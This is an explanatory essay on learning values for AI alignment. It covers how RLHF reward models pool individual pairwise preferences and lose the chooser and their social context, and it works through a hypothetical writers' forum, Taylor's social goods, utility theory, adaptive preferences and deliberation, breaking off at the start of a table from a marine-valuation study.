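# Learning Values from Communities and from Individual Users in AI Alignment

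## What is being learned, and from whom?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people want them to, or as they ought to. Value learning is the part of alignment that tries to use what people choose, say or do to infer what an AI system should aim at or respect. Large language models, which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, need alignment because they are first trained to predict how a text will continue, and a likely continuation may be false, abusive or useless. Developers therefore train the model a second time, on human judgements of its answers.

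Those judgements usually come from people working separately. Each person reads two answers and picks the better one, and the developer pools many thousands of these choices. But much of what people care about involves other people, such as whether people in a group can trust each other or what a profession expects of its members. Researchers disagree about whether separate choices can reflect values of this kind, and about whether asking communities would work any better.

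### The terms, and a forum of 100 writers

In a hypothetical writers' forum, each of the 100 members uses an AI assistant to draft comments on other members' work. When they compare two versions of a comment on the same weak short story, 60 pick the blunt one ("the ending doesn't work, cut it") and 40 pick the gentle one ("the ending might land harder if it came sooner").

Each pick expresses a *preference*, a ranking of one option above another by a person or group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". That form doesn't include a reason for the preference. The reason can be a *value*, which is what someone takes to be worth caring about. People can have the same preference because of different values. Two members may both pick the blunt comment, one because she values honesty and the other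 because he values his time. A shared value can also lead to opposite preferences. A third member may value honesty just as much but pick the gentle comment, because in her experience people only take in criticism that doesn't sting.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel made the separation explicit for AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), which distinguishes six things a system might follow: a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences (those that behaviour shows), informed preferences, interests, and values. His account of values draws partly on social psychology, which understands them as ideals that members of a culture share about what is good or bad. This reading tends to treat values as belonging to a group, whereas the plain definition above leaves open whether the holder of a value is one person or many.

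A *norm* is a group's shared expectation about how its members ought to act. According to a review of *Norms in the Wild* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri understands norms as rules that people prefer to follow on certain conditions, which concern what they expect others to do and what they believe others expect of them. A forum member may write bluntly because everyone else does and because she thinks they would find anything softer evasive. She would stop if the others did, but someone who sees only that she picked the blunt comment can't tell that her preference depends on them.

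The term *relational value* comes from conservation research. *Why protect nature?* (Chan, Balvanera and colleagues, 2016) proposed it as a third class of value, alongside nature's usefulness to people and its worth in itself. *Relational values resonate broadly and differently than intrinsic or instrumental values* (Klain, Olmsted and colleagues, 2017) defines it broadly as values that link people and ecosystems. In the wider sense needed for AI, a relational value is one whose content refers to a relationship or shared practice. On the forum, an example would be trust among members that a reader who praises a draft means it, which no member can have alone.

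A *community*, finally, is a set of people linked by shared practices, norms or ties. The forum is a community in this sense, while left-handed novelists are only a demographic category. A hospital example in Li's *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (2026) suggests why the difference matters in practice. Nurses and physicians work under common principles of medical ethics, but nurses may learn to put holistic care and advocacy for the patient first, while physicians may concentrate on accurate diagnosis and treatment. A developer who pools the two professions' preferences may miss this difference in priorities.

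The central dispute concerns *self-standing preferences*, which an outsider can understand and give weight to without knowing the holder's social setting. A member's wish for larger type on the screen is probably self-standing. It is much less clear whether her choice between the blunt and the gentle comment is, but the usual training method treats both preferences the same way.

### How picks become a score

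That method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to train software agents on video games and simulated robot tasks. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked the better clip. An average answer took them three to five seconds. Five years later Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors as labelers and worked in three steps:

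1. Labelers write good answers to prompts, and the developers train the model to imitate them (about 13,000 prompts).
2. The model produces between four and nine answers to a prompt, and a labeler ranks them. The developers split each ranking into pairs and train a second model, the *reward model*, to give every answer a numerical score that fits the labelers' choices (about 33,000 prompts).
3. The language model answers further prompts (about 31,000), and a learning algorithm adjusts it so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model of step 1.

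Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) states that most providers still depend heavily on RLHF, although they also use other techniques and disclose little about the process.

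Step 2 needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the canonical reward model from a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If $r(a)$ and $r(b)$ are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person picks $a$ over $b$ is

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r(a) - r(b)))}$$

Suppose the blunt comment scores 2 and the gentle one scores 1. With a gap of 1, $\exp(-1)$ is about 0.37, so the probability of a blunt pick is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. The probability depends only on the gap, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

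In training, the picks are known and the scores are not, so the developers adjust the scores until the formula's predicted probabilities fit the picks. The penalty for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeler's choice. With a gap of 1, the penalty is $-\ln 0.73$, or 0.31, for a blunt pick and 1.31 for a gentle pick. For the forum's 60 blunt and 40 gentle picks, the gap with the lowest total penalty is $\ln(60/40)$, about 0.41, which makes the predicted probability of a blunt pick exactly 0.60.

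### Where the chooser drops out

The formula contains two scores but no term for the person who chose. In the version that Ouyang and colleagues trained, the score depends only on the prompt and the answer. Earlier, Christiano and colleagues stored each judgement as a triple of two clips and a choice, which also left out who made the choice.

On the forum, a gap of 0.41 fits 60 members who would pick blunt every time and 40 who would pick gentle every time. It fits equally well 100 members who each pick blunt six times out of ten. The pooled picks are identical in both cases, but only the first has two camps, which a developer could satisfy by giving them different assistants. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives a more general result, which it credits to Qin and colleagues: when annotators differ and the data contain only pairwise preferences, no finite dataset identifies how the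 underlying preferences are distributed. Rankings of three or more answers are necessary. InstructGPT's labelers did produce such rankings, but the training split them into pairs.

Because the formula deals in probabilities, developers can easily read disagreement as error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the model accommodates a "noisy or unreliable oracle", meaning the human labeler. Christiano and colleagues went further and assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random. This is reasonable enough when the question is which clip looks more like a backflip. Some variants do take account of who is choosing. CrowdBT, described in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), estimates the probability that each evaluator agrees with the true ranking. But this presupposes that a true ranking exists, and in the forum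 it would tend to rate the 40 gentle members as poor judges.

Evidence for pooling comes from the same InstructGPT study. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the unfamiliar labelers 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the labelers they had trained on, so who made the choices mattered fairly little within that team. But the team was narrow, consisting mostly of English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia whom OpenAI had selected partly for their agreement with its researchers. Even they agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons. To save money, a single contractor labelled most of the items, so any disagreement on those items went unrecorded.

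Preference data can record slightly more about the setting of a choice than about the person choosing, because the prompt can describe the setting. If a forum member tells her assistant that the author is sixteen and has never posted before, the reward model can use that information, but any detail that nobody types is lost. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their labelers could not see the contexts in which people would read a given answer. A labeler would also miss a custom of going easy on first drafts if every member knew it and so nobody mentioned it. Labelers make their own choices in a particular setting too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes preference data as judgements that people make under instructions, cultural context and time pressure, while the usual dataset holds a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one.

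One fix is to keep a separate score for every user. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) replaces the common score in the formula with a function $f_u$, fitted to the comparisons made by user $u$. This distinguishes the two camps on the forum from the waverers, provided each member supplies enough comparisons. On its own, it does not account for the setting, so the member who is blunt only because the others are would look like someone who enjoys bluntness.

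### Respondent, object and beneficiary

People who argue over "individual" and "community" values are often arguing about different things. They may mean the *respondent* (whoever the developer asks), the *object* (what the question is about), or the *beneficiary* (whoever the trained system serves). Each can be individual or communal, independently of the others.

| | Individual | Community |
|---|---|---|
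| Respondent | One member, alone at a screen | Members who talk it over and answer together |
| Object | "Which comment would you rather get on your own draft?" | "How should members here comment on each other's drafts?" |
| Beneficiary | The member whose assistant it is | The whole forum, through one shared assistant |

The respondents, the object and the beneficiary can each be individual or communal, in any combination. A moderator could ask each member privately how people on the forum should comment, and use the replies to train one shared assistant. The respondents would then be individuals, while the object and the beneficiary would be communal. Or the members could meet and agree as a group that each person's assistant should follow that person's own taste, a collective decision to serve individuals. Whether a developer asks people separately or as a group therefore doesn't determine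 whether the result is individual or communal.

On the forum, one person uses the assistant to write a comment and someone else reads it. An assistant that suits a blunt member perfectly will still expose other people to blunt comments, so even the most personal version of the system affects people it does not serve.

InstructGPT's respondents were contractors, who had to infer what the writer of a prompt wanted. Its intended beneficiaries were OpenAI's customers and the customers' own users. Under the heading "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues discuss the labelers, the researchers who wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room, the customers who supplied the prompts, the end users, and the wider public whom the system may affect. They do not claim that the labelers, the researchers or the customers were the right source of preferences. Their account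 also complicates the idea that RLHF collects purely individual preferences, because the labelers judged alone but were paid, followed common instructions, and could ask in the chat room what counted as a good answer.

The object is the easiest of the three to overlook because a pairwise choice doesn't show it. The 60 members who picked the blunt comment might have meant that they would rather post it, that they would rather receive it, or that such comments are good for the forum. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale criticize pairwise comparison in general for giving annotators no way to separate a personal preference from a view of the public good, and for recording neither their reasons nor the strength of the preference.

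They looked instead at short, open answers from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries about how an AI language model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and most other values came up in fewer than a quarter of the answers. People meant different things by truthfulness: some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and others wanted unpopular views to get a hearing. Many also separated what an AI should do by default from what it should do on request, a distinction they could not have expressed by choosing between two answers. The median time for the whole survey, about 20 questions, was 13 minutes, so the answers indicate what came to mind first and perhaps not much more. The respondents still answered as individuals, but changing the form of the question was enough to bring out differences that pairwise data would have hidden.

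### What 94 papers meant by "values"

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined how carefully the research literature keeps these things apart. They started with four influential papers, including the RLHF papers by Christiano et al. and Ouyang et al., and gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by number of citations, discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two team members read each paper and answered a fixed list of questions about it.

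Of the 94 papers, 79% neither defined nor described values. Most (82%) used preferences as a proxy for values, while 9% based values on principles. No specific group whose values the system should follow was named in 91% of the papers. According to the review, most papers took an individual rather than a collective approach to values.

Some of these findings are better supported than others. Smart and colleagues report how often two readers gave the same answer, along with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

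| Question about each paper | Finding | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it define value? | 79% do not | 75.1% | 0.221 |
| Preferences or principles? | 82% preferences | 85.5% | 0.467 |
| Does it state whose values? | 91% name no group | 80.1% | 0.302 |
| Individual or collective? | Mostly individual | 60.8% | 0.028 |

Kappa can understate agreement when nearly every paper gets the same answer, which probably explains some of the low values in the first three rows, but not the one in the last row. On an adjusted version of kappa meant for lopsided answers, the first three questions score between 0.50 and 0.71, and the individual-or-collective question scores 0.22. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure, is low for all four questions and not distinctly lower for that one. The review's text gives average agreement as around 85%, but the fifteen raw figures in its table average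 about 70%.

The claim that alignment research treats values individually may well be true, but this review is weak evidence for it. The wording of the review's question may be part of the problem. One option is that values are "observed, measured, or determined" in one-on-one interactions, and the other is that they "arise over" communities and groups. These options can overlap, because the first concerns who is measured and the second concerns where values arise. A paper based on questioning people one at a time about their group's norms fits both, so two careful readers could easily classify it differently.

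The sampling also calls for some caution. All four starting papers are about training on human preferences, so the papers that cite them were always likely to use preferences, and the 82% doesn't represent alignment research as a whole. The people who read the papers also wrote the study, and one of their starting papers was a critique of preference-based alignment by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. The figures of 79% and 91% depend less on the choice of starting papers, and they fit what Ouyang and colleagues conceded about their own work in 2022. But the sample stops in 2024, so it leaves out the papers of 2025 and 2026, including recent work on pluralistic alignment, which aims to represent differing values instead of a single average.

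## Can one user's preferences be taken as they stand?

A member of a writers' forum tells her assistant to keep her comments blunt. The forum may have caused this preference, if she wrote gently until she joined. She may want to write as the other members do, in which case the forum is part of what she prefers. Or the others may have mocked her gentle comments until she gave them up, which would give an outsider a reason to discount the preference. People who call preferences "socially constructed" can mean any of these, and a developer who wants to learn from her choice should respond differently to each.

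### Cause, content and weight

Hardly anyone disputes that social settings shape what people prefer. Rothfork's course notes, *Notes, Questions & Answers & #10*, quote the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor calling a wholly unattached self a "human impossibility". In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) list several ways preferences change: people adapt to what is available, learn what they enjoy, reconsider what they care about, and sometimes try to change their tastes, for instance by practising an art to appreciate it. Most alignment methods nevertheless treat the preferences they collect as static and independent of other people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is reasonable for short interactions that have little to do with the user's wider social life.

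A preference can come from other people without being about them. A forum member may love semicolons because a teacher loved them, but her preference is about punctuation, and an assistant can satisfy it without knowing anything about the teacher. A preference can also be about a community that didn't shape it, as when a newcomer wants to fit in with the forum before it has had time to influence her.

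One way to tell the two apart is to ask her today how her assistant should write if everyone else wrote bluntly, and how it should write if everyone else wrote gently. If the forum merely caused a taste for bluntness, she will say "blunt" both times. If she prefers to match the others, her answer will switch, although nothing about her has changed between the two questions.

We also can't decide how much weight a preference deserves by whether it concerns other people. One community member may want beginners to feel welcome while another wants to see them humiliated, and few of us would give these two preferences equal weight. A preference that concerns only the user can also look suspect. For example, someone who has never been able to afford decent glasses may report that small type suits her fine.

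A social origin is not enough reason for a developer to discount a preference, because all preferences have social origins, including the developer's own. To discount only some preferences, the developer needs a view about which influences are bad.

### A blunt forum whose members would rather be gentle

The content claim is the one that can ruin a training set without anyone noticing. Suppose the forum's 100 members all want the same thing, instead of splitting 60 to 40 as before. On a scale of how well things go for her, each member gets 3 if everyone writes gently, 2 if everyone writes bluntly, and 0 if her own comments differ in tone from everyone else's.

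| | She writes gently | She writes bluntly |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else writes gently | 3 | 0 |
| Everyone else writes bluntly | 0 | 2 |

Comments on the forum are currently blunt. A developer asks each of the 100 members in private, "How should the assistant draft your comments?" Among blunt comments, writing bluntly is worth 2 to a member and writing gently is worth 0, so all 100 say "blunt". The developer then asks, again in private, "Which practice should the whole forum have?" A gentle forum is worth 3 to each member and a blunt one is worth 2, so all 100 say "gentle".

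Both answers are honest, and both come from the same table. But a reward model trained on the drafting answers gets 100 blunt picks and no gentle ones. Under the formula from the previous section, the best gap between the two scores is the logarithm of 100/0, which has no finite value, so training would keep widening the gap for as long as it ran. The assistant would become extremely confident in a practice that every member considers second best. Hiring more labelers wouldn't help, since they would all give the same answer. The drafting picks mostly record the forum's current practice, since the same people with the same values would all have picked "gentle" if the forum had been gentle when the developer arrived.

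The developer's mistake was in what it asked about, and asking the community as a group instead of its members individually would not have fixed it. If the members met to discuss how their assistants should draft, but each took everyone else's writing as fixed, they would still say "blunt". A single member answering alone can fill in all four cells of the table if the developer asks her about all four.

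The developer also has to apply each answer only to the question it was given to. Suppose one member answers "gentle" when asked about the whole forum, and the developer sets her assistant to gentle while the others stay blunt. She drops from 2 to 0. Her answer supports changing all the assistants together. One company that serves the whole forum could do that overnight, but no member can do it alone.

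The table leaves out mixed forums, which are the usual kind. Suppose that each comment has one reader, drawn at random, and that the writer gets 3 if both of them are gentle writers, 2 if both are blunt, and 0 otherwise. If she expects a share $p$ of the others to be gentle, writing gently is worth $3p$ to her on average and writing bluntly is worth $2(1-p)$. Gentle is the better choice when

$$3p > 2(1-p), \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.4$$

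Two members with identical values will therefore give opposite answers if one expects 30% of the forum to be gentle and the other expects 50%. A developer would mistake their different predictions about other members for a disagreement about style.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give an example in which it matters what the preferences are about. Suppose users are asked whether they would personally enjoy a language model that can produce copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Pooling their answers with equal weight seems fine for measuring what they would enjoy, but it is a poor measure of whether such a model ought to exist, all things considered, because nobody asked about the legal and moral issues, and many of the same users might well have had views on them.

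The forum example is simple because it assumes that the members know their own payoffs. They can all picture a gentle forum, and they all rate it the same way. The example also leaves out why gentle is better, which is a question for the richer models of value discussed later. It shows only that individual answers can be sincere, unanimous and accurate, and still mislead a developer who doesn't know what conditions they depended on.

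### Taylor's irreducibly social goods

Taylor argued for something stronger than conditional preferences. In his 1990 article "Irreducibly Social Goods", he attacked the idea that all goods are ultimately the goods of individuals. Vuille reconstructs the argument and quotes it at length in a master's thesis from Neuchâtel, *La notion taylorienne de bien irréductiblement social* (2013).

Taylor begins with a good that does break down into individual goods. A dam protects everyone who lives by a stream from flooding, and its value is just its value to each of them separately. It protects them all at once only because technology is limited. Taylor imagines that with better technology he could protect his own property with a force field while his neighbours were flooded.

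Taylor then turns to goods that need a background of shared meaning. A person alone on an island can wave a hand, but waving can be a greeting only in a society that treats it as one. Taylor thinks many of the things people value are like this, and one of his examples, relations of frankness and equality, could have come from the forum. People can value such relations only where their culture has made sense of them. He suggests that in a hierarchical society such as medieval Japan, they would seem incomprehensible or even reprehensible.

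Taylor argues that if frank and equal relations are good, then the culture that makes them possible is also good, other things being equal. The culture isn't good merely as a means, because a means could in principle be replaced, as the force field replaces the dam, and there is no other way to get these relations. Rothfork's *Notes, Questions & Answers & #7* quotes the article as saying that such cultures are worth fostering "not as contingent instruments, but for themselves". Taylor calls this good "inherently social" because a culture is a feature of a whole society and nobody can have one installed on his own property.

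Another group of Taylor's examples rests on a difference between what is *convergent* and what is *common*. Two strangers sit opposite each other in a hot train, both mopping their foreheads. Each can see that the other is hot, but their experience is still convergent, because each has it separately. Then one of them remarks on the heat, the other agrees, and the heat becomes common, something they attend to together. Taylor holds that friendship and citizenship in a self-governing state have value that is common in this sense.

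Vuille is sympathetic to the project but thinks the argument about culture fails, for three reasons. Coffee, films and music are impossible without matter, yet nobody concludes that matter is valuable for its own sake. People can also be shut out of the benefits of a culture, by being denied an education or political freedom, so the contrast with the dam is less sharp than Taylor needs. And saying that a society values generosity seems to be the same as saying that its members do.

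The comparison with matter is clever but perhaps a little unfair. Everything depends on matter, good or bad, whereas a practice of frankness is part of what makes a particular remark frank and not just rude. So Taylor can claim a closer connection than the one between coffee and atoms. But I don't think this fully establishes his conclusion, and the objection about generosity is harder to answer.

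Vuille's replacement definition is more modest and more useful here. It covers things that are good for one person only if they are also good for others. His examples are friendship, love, parties and sporting competitions. Nobody enjoys a party if all the other guests are miserable, and a race is dull if the other runners don't care about winning. Trust on the forum also fits, since a reader's praise is worth having only if the reader cares about giving it honestly. Vuille admits that this definition does not have the political and moral implications Taylor wanted.

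The forum table has the same structure. Every number in it belongs to some member, so it includes no good separate from what is good for the 100 people. But each member's number depends on what the others do. Taylor was right that one can't find out how good a practice is by valuing it for each person in isolation and adding up the results, but this doesn't show that the practice is good for anything other than people.

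### What a utility function can hold

An individualist could point out that decision theory already covers this. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. An outcome can include anything, such as what other people do, whether they trust each other, and whether a custom survives. The forum table is itself an individual's utility function.

The economist John Harsanyi is a good source for this reply. In his 1955 article on welfare and individualistic ethics he allowed a person's actual preferences to rest on self-interest or on any other basis. The theorem in that article, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues restate it for AI, starts from people whose preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory (roughly, consistency conditions on choices between gambles) and who share the same beliefs. If an AI system obeys the same axioms, and prefers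 one outcome to another whenever everybody does, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

Nothing in the proof requires the $U_i$ to be selfish. With equal weights of 1, a gentle forum scores 300 and a blunt one 200, so an entirely individualist calculation recommends the gentle practice. It gets there because $x$ stands for a state of the whole forum. Had the developer put the drafting picks in its place, the same calculation would have recommended bluntness. (Whether a weighted sum is a good way to combine people who disagree is a separate matter, for a later section.)

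This reply seems to me correct about what can be represented in principle, with one exception. Some people can't rank two options but don't regard them as equal either, because the options are good in such different ways. A member might see honesty and belonging this way. Assigning each option a single utility number would represent her as either preferring one or valuing them exactly equally. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that people's preferences do have such gaps.

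In practice the reply runs into more trouble. Reinforcement learning usually works with a *reward function*, which scores each step and adds up the scores:

$$U = R(s_1,a_1) + R(s_2,a_2) + \dots + R(s_T,a_T)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action. Suppose a member promises on Monday to read a friend's draft on Friday. Whether she keeps a promise by reading it depends on what she said on Monday, so the Friday score can reflect the promise only if the developer has thought to record it in the state. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give promise-keeping as an example of what reward functions can't easily express. A lot of relational value is hard to express for the same reason, because trust depends on past events.

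A utility function over whole histories can account for the promise, but functions of this kind can account for any behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. She may like apples more, but her behaviour fits equally well with a function that gives the value 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases and to nothing else. Her choices can't rule out this function without some restriction on which functions are plausible.

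A more realistic version of the same problem arises in the forum, where three members could have quite different utility functions and still be indistinguishable in the data.

| Member | Pick while the forum is blunt | Pick if it were gentle | Practice she wants for the forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to fit in, likes gentle forums best | Blunt | Gentle | Gentle |
| Wants to fit in, likes blunt forums best | Blunt | Gentle | Blunt |
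| Simply likes writing bluntly | Blunt | Blunt | Blunt |

The individualist is right that each of these women has a utility function that covers her social preferences. But this only means that her preferences can be written in that notation. The developer still has to find out which function she has, either by asking about situations other than the current one or by seeing the practice change.

### Why a richer model of preferences is only a partial answer

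Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept only in part that one user's preferences can be taken as they stand. They observe that alignment researchers often aim at self-regarding preferences, meaning a person's judgements about what would be best for her alone. Many preferences are instead *interdependent*. The influence of others may be merely instrumental, as when someone follows a norm because it is convenient, or constitutive, as with a parent's concern for a child or a feminist's desire to uphold a norm of equality. The influence on the forum's blunt members is instrumental, since they go along because they would lose 2 by being out of step.

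One can model constitutive influence with *recursive* utility functions, in which one person's utility contains another's. Say that Ana and Ben are friends on the forum, and each gives half weight to how the other is doing. Something happens that is worth 1 to Ana directly and nothing to Ben. Then

$$U_A = 1 + 0.5\,U_B \quad \text{and} \quad U_B = 0.5\,U_A$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $U_A = 1 + 0.25\,U_A$, so $U_A$ is 4/3 and $U_B$ is 2/3. Ben is better off because Ana is, and his pleasure for her raises her welfare further. The model is coherent and easy to solve, and it captures how each person's welfare affects the other's, which separate scores for Ana and Ben would miss.

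Suppose instead that Ana moderates the forum and has a temper, and that Ben, who isn't her friend, has learned over the years to want whatever keeps her happy. His utility may still contain half of hers, in which case the equations and the recommendation to an AI system that serves Ben are the same as before. The main objection is that a recursive model aims to satisfy preferences without representing the values and norms that produced them, so it provides no way to judge whether Ana's influence on Ben is appropriate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that many norms are oppressive and shape preferences against a person's own interests. An assistant might then serve several sets of preferences, such as Ben's current ones or those he would have without Ana, and the model provides no way to choose between them.

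If a developer sums utilities that include people's concern for each other, popular members count for more, a further difficulty that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't raise in this form. In the example, the two utilities add up to 2, although the original benefit was worth 1. If the same benefit had gone to a member nobody was attached to, the total would have been 1. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do separate *welfare preferences*, which leave out concern for other people's welfare, from preferences about what is good overall, and they think Harsanyi's theorem applies most naturally to welfare preferences. Summing only these removes the double counting. It also removes the parent's concern for the child, but not the benefit a writer gets from being able to trust her readers.

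The objection leaves the content claim untouched, since recursive models do represent preferences that are about other people. It does show that these models can't determine how much weight those preferences deserve, but that problem isn't unique to utility functions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather align an assistant with standards for its role, negotiated by the people affected, but the same oppressive norms will have shaped those people too. Ben, for example, would vote with Ana in the negotiation. Any proposal needs to explain which influences spoil a preference, and the paper, which describes its own arguments as brief and not decisive, doesn't do so.

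### When a preference may deserve less weight

Adaptive preferences are preferences that have adjusted to what a person can get. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) starts from the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster worried about theories that measure how well a society is doing by how far people get what they want. If wants shrink to fit what is available, a society can score well by offering very little. He accepted that a person may deliberately stop wanting what she can't have, but objected when the change happens without her awareness, driven by the discomfort of wanting something out of reach.

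Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum applied this idea to poverty and the position of women. Sen argued that people who live with long deprivation often adjust their desires to what seems feasible, because life would be unbearable otherwise, so their satisfaction is a bad guide to how they are faring. Both preferred to look at what people are actually able to do and be, and Nussbaum drew up a list of central capabilities to judge by, such as bodily health and control over one's environment. Elster's test depends on how a preference came about, which an AI developer can almost never see. Nussbaum's standard is easier to apply from outside, but somebody has to write the list, and a user may reasonably question that person's authority to do so.

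When the forum's members pick blunt drafts, they are making the best of the practice they have. Their picks are not adaptive preferences, because every member still thinks a gentle forum would be better and says so when asked. Critics sometimes mistake a sensible response to bad options for a damaged preference. The two call for opposite treatment, and telling a prudent person that she doesn't know what she wants is both insulting and false.

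Adaptation would look different. Suppose that after years of bluntness a member's rating of the gentle forum falls from 3 to 1, while she rates the blunt one 2. Asked which practice the forum should have, she now says "blunt". Changing what the question is about no longer helps, because she gives the same answer to both questions. She might have soured on gentleness because it seemed unattainable, or she might have learned that blunt criticism improved her stories. Her ratings are the same in both cases, but most people would say that her new preference deserves full weight if she learned something and less if she merely gave up.

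Elster told these apart by asking whether the change would reverse if the option became available again. One could test this by making the forum gentle for three months and then asking her again. If she goes back to 3, that is some evidence of sour grapes. It isn't conclusive, because she may just have got used to gentleness during those months.

Alignment researchers often propose aiming for what a user would want if she were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this when her preferences changed because she learned something or thought harder. They argue that it doesn't work when her preferences adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment, because the later preferences are no better or worse informed than the earlier ones. For example, a forum member who has soured may already know every relevant fact about gentle forums, so more information might not change what she wants.

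Philosophers of *relational autonomy* ask when a preference is truly a person's own. The collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000), edited by Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, brought together feminist work that rejects the picture of the autonomous person as someone free of other people's influence. People learn from parents, friends and teachers to reflect, trust their own judgement and argue back, and many go on needing others in order to do it. So social influence can *raise* the weight that a preference deserves. If a member settled on bluntness after long arguments with friends who disagreed with her, her preference has, if anything, a stronger claim to be taken as it stands than that of someone who never discussed it.

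These philosophers disagree about what autonomy requires. On procedural accounts, a preference is autonomous if the person would endorse it after suitable reflection, whatever its content. Ben's deference to Ana would count as autonomous if he thought it over and stood by it. Stoljar argued that this standard is too permissive, because someone can reflect carefully and still reason from an oppressive norm she has absorbed. Marina Oshana went further and made autonomy depend on a person's actual circumstances, so that someone under another's control isn't autonomous even if she is content with the arrangement. If Ana can throw Ben off the forum at will, then on Oshana's view that power is the problem, and how sincerely he reflects hardly matters.

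The dispute is hard to settle because both positions can have very bad results. Procedural accounts can endorse a thoroughly dominated person's acceptance of domination. Stronger accounts let outsiders overrule people whose lives they dislike, and an AI company with millions of users is an especially poor choice for that role. Developers can still address part of the problem without taking a side, because if a member fears the consequences of answering, her answer is weak evidence even of what she prefers now. They can find out whether she could have answered differently without being punished, and they can ask her where no moderator will see the reply.

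### Whose claim is it?

The individualist has another reply, which doesn't depend on utility functions. Even if many values are about relationships and no one could hold them without a culture, it may still be true that only individuals have moral claims. If somebody destroys the trust on the forum, they wrong the members who relied on it, not the forum itself.

Taylor's examples can be read this way. Rothfork points to a passage in which Taylor treats taking part in one's own government as an essential component of human dignity. This good is fully social, since no one can be a self-governing citizen alone, but the dignity belongs to the individual citizen. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, though critical of preferences, reach a similar position. They want the standards for AI systems to be justifiable to each stakeholder, on grounds that none could reasonably reject. This combines individualism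 about who has claims with a thoroughly social account of what people value, and the two are consistent.

The combination is harder to defend when a practice matters but no one alive now seems to lose by its ending. Suppose the forum's members leave one by one, each content to go, and a way of reading each other's work that took twenty years to develop disappears. Someone who agrees with Taylor that a culture can be good for itself will say that something valuable has gone. An individualist can agree that this is a pity but deny that anyone was wronged. A dying language is a harder case, since its speakers may want it to outlive them, and the individualist has to appeal to their wishes about the future or to the interests of people not yet born. I find the appeal to wishes good enough in most cases. It is weakest when the last speakers have themselves stopped caring, and then the answer depends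 on whether something can be a loss without being a loss to anyone.

If only individuals have claims, a developer can't cite the forum's tradition as a reason against letting a member write differently unless he can say how the tradition benefits the people who live with it. Often he can, for example when the tradition helps them trust each other, but he has to learn that from them. He doesn't need to ask them before giving a member larger type on her own screen.

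## Does a group give a different answer from its members asked one by one?

A developer who wants to know what the forum's customs do for its members can send each member a private form or bring them together to talk. Talking takes longer and costs more, so it is worthwhile only if it adds something. Supporters of *deliberation*, in which people exchange reasons and may revise their views before judging, expect members to learn from each other, while sceptics expect the timid to give way to the confident. Both can be right about the same meeting, and both predict that the group's answer will differ from what members say alone.

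Researchers who try to put a value on nature also have to choose between asking a group and asking its members one by one, and one study did both with the same people.

### What divers and anglers would pay

In 2013 the UK was considering 127 new marine conservation zones off England and 33 further protected areas off Scotland. Kenter, Jobstvogt and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of information, value-deliberation and group-based decision-making*, surveyed 1,683 divers and sea anglers online about such areas. Each respondent saw four imaginary sites, which differed in features such as habitat, wrecks, large fish and distance from home. For each site, they ticked how much they would give, up to £40, as a one-off donation to a local trust to protect it.

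A few months later, 130 people came to 11 workshops of about four hours each. Of these, 95 had also completed the survey, and the study compares their answers across five valuations. The workshops began with about 40 minutes of information, including a talk on the government's plans and a discussion of marine habitats. Participants then valued four sites individually, then discussed them as a group. In a second session of about 40 minutes, they told stories about places that mattered to them, picked their five most important values from a long list (such as honesty, freedom and a sense of belonging), and talked about how these related to diving and angling. Then they valued four new sites, again individually and as a group.

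| Stage | Who answered | After what | Mean amount | Change from survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
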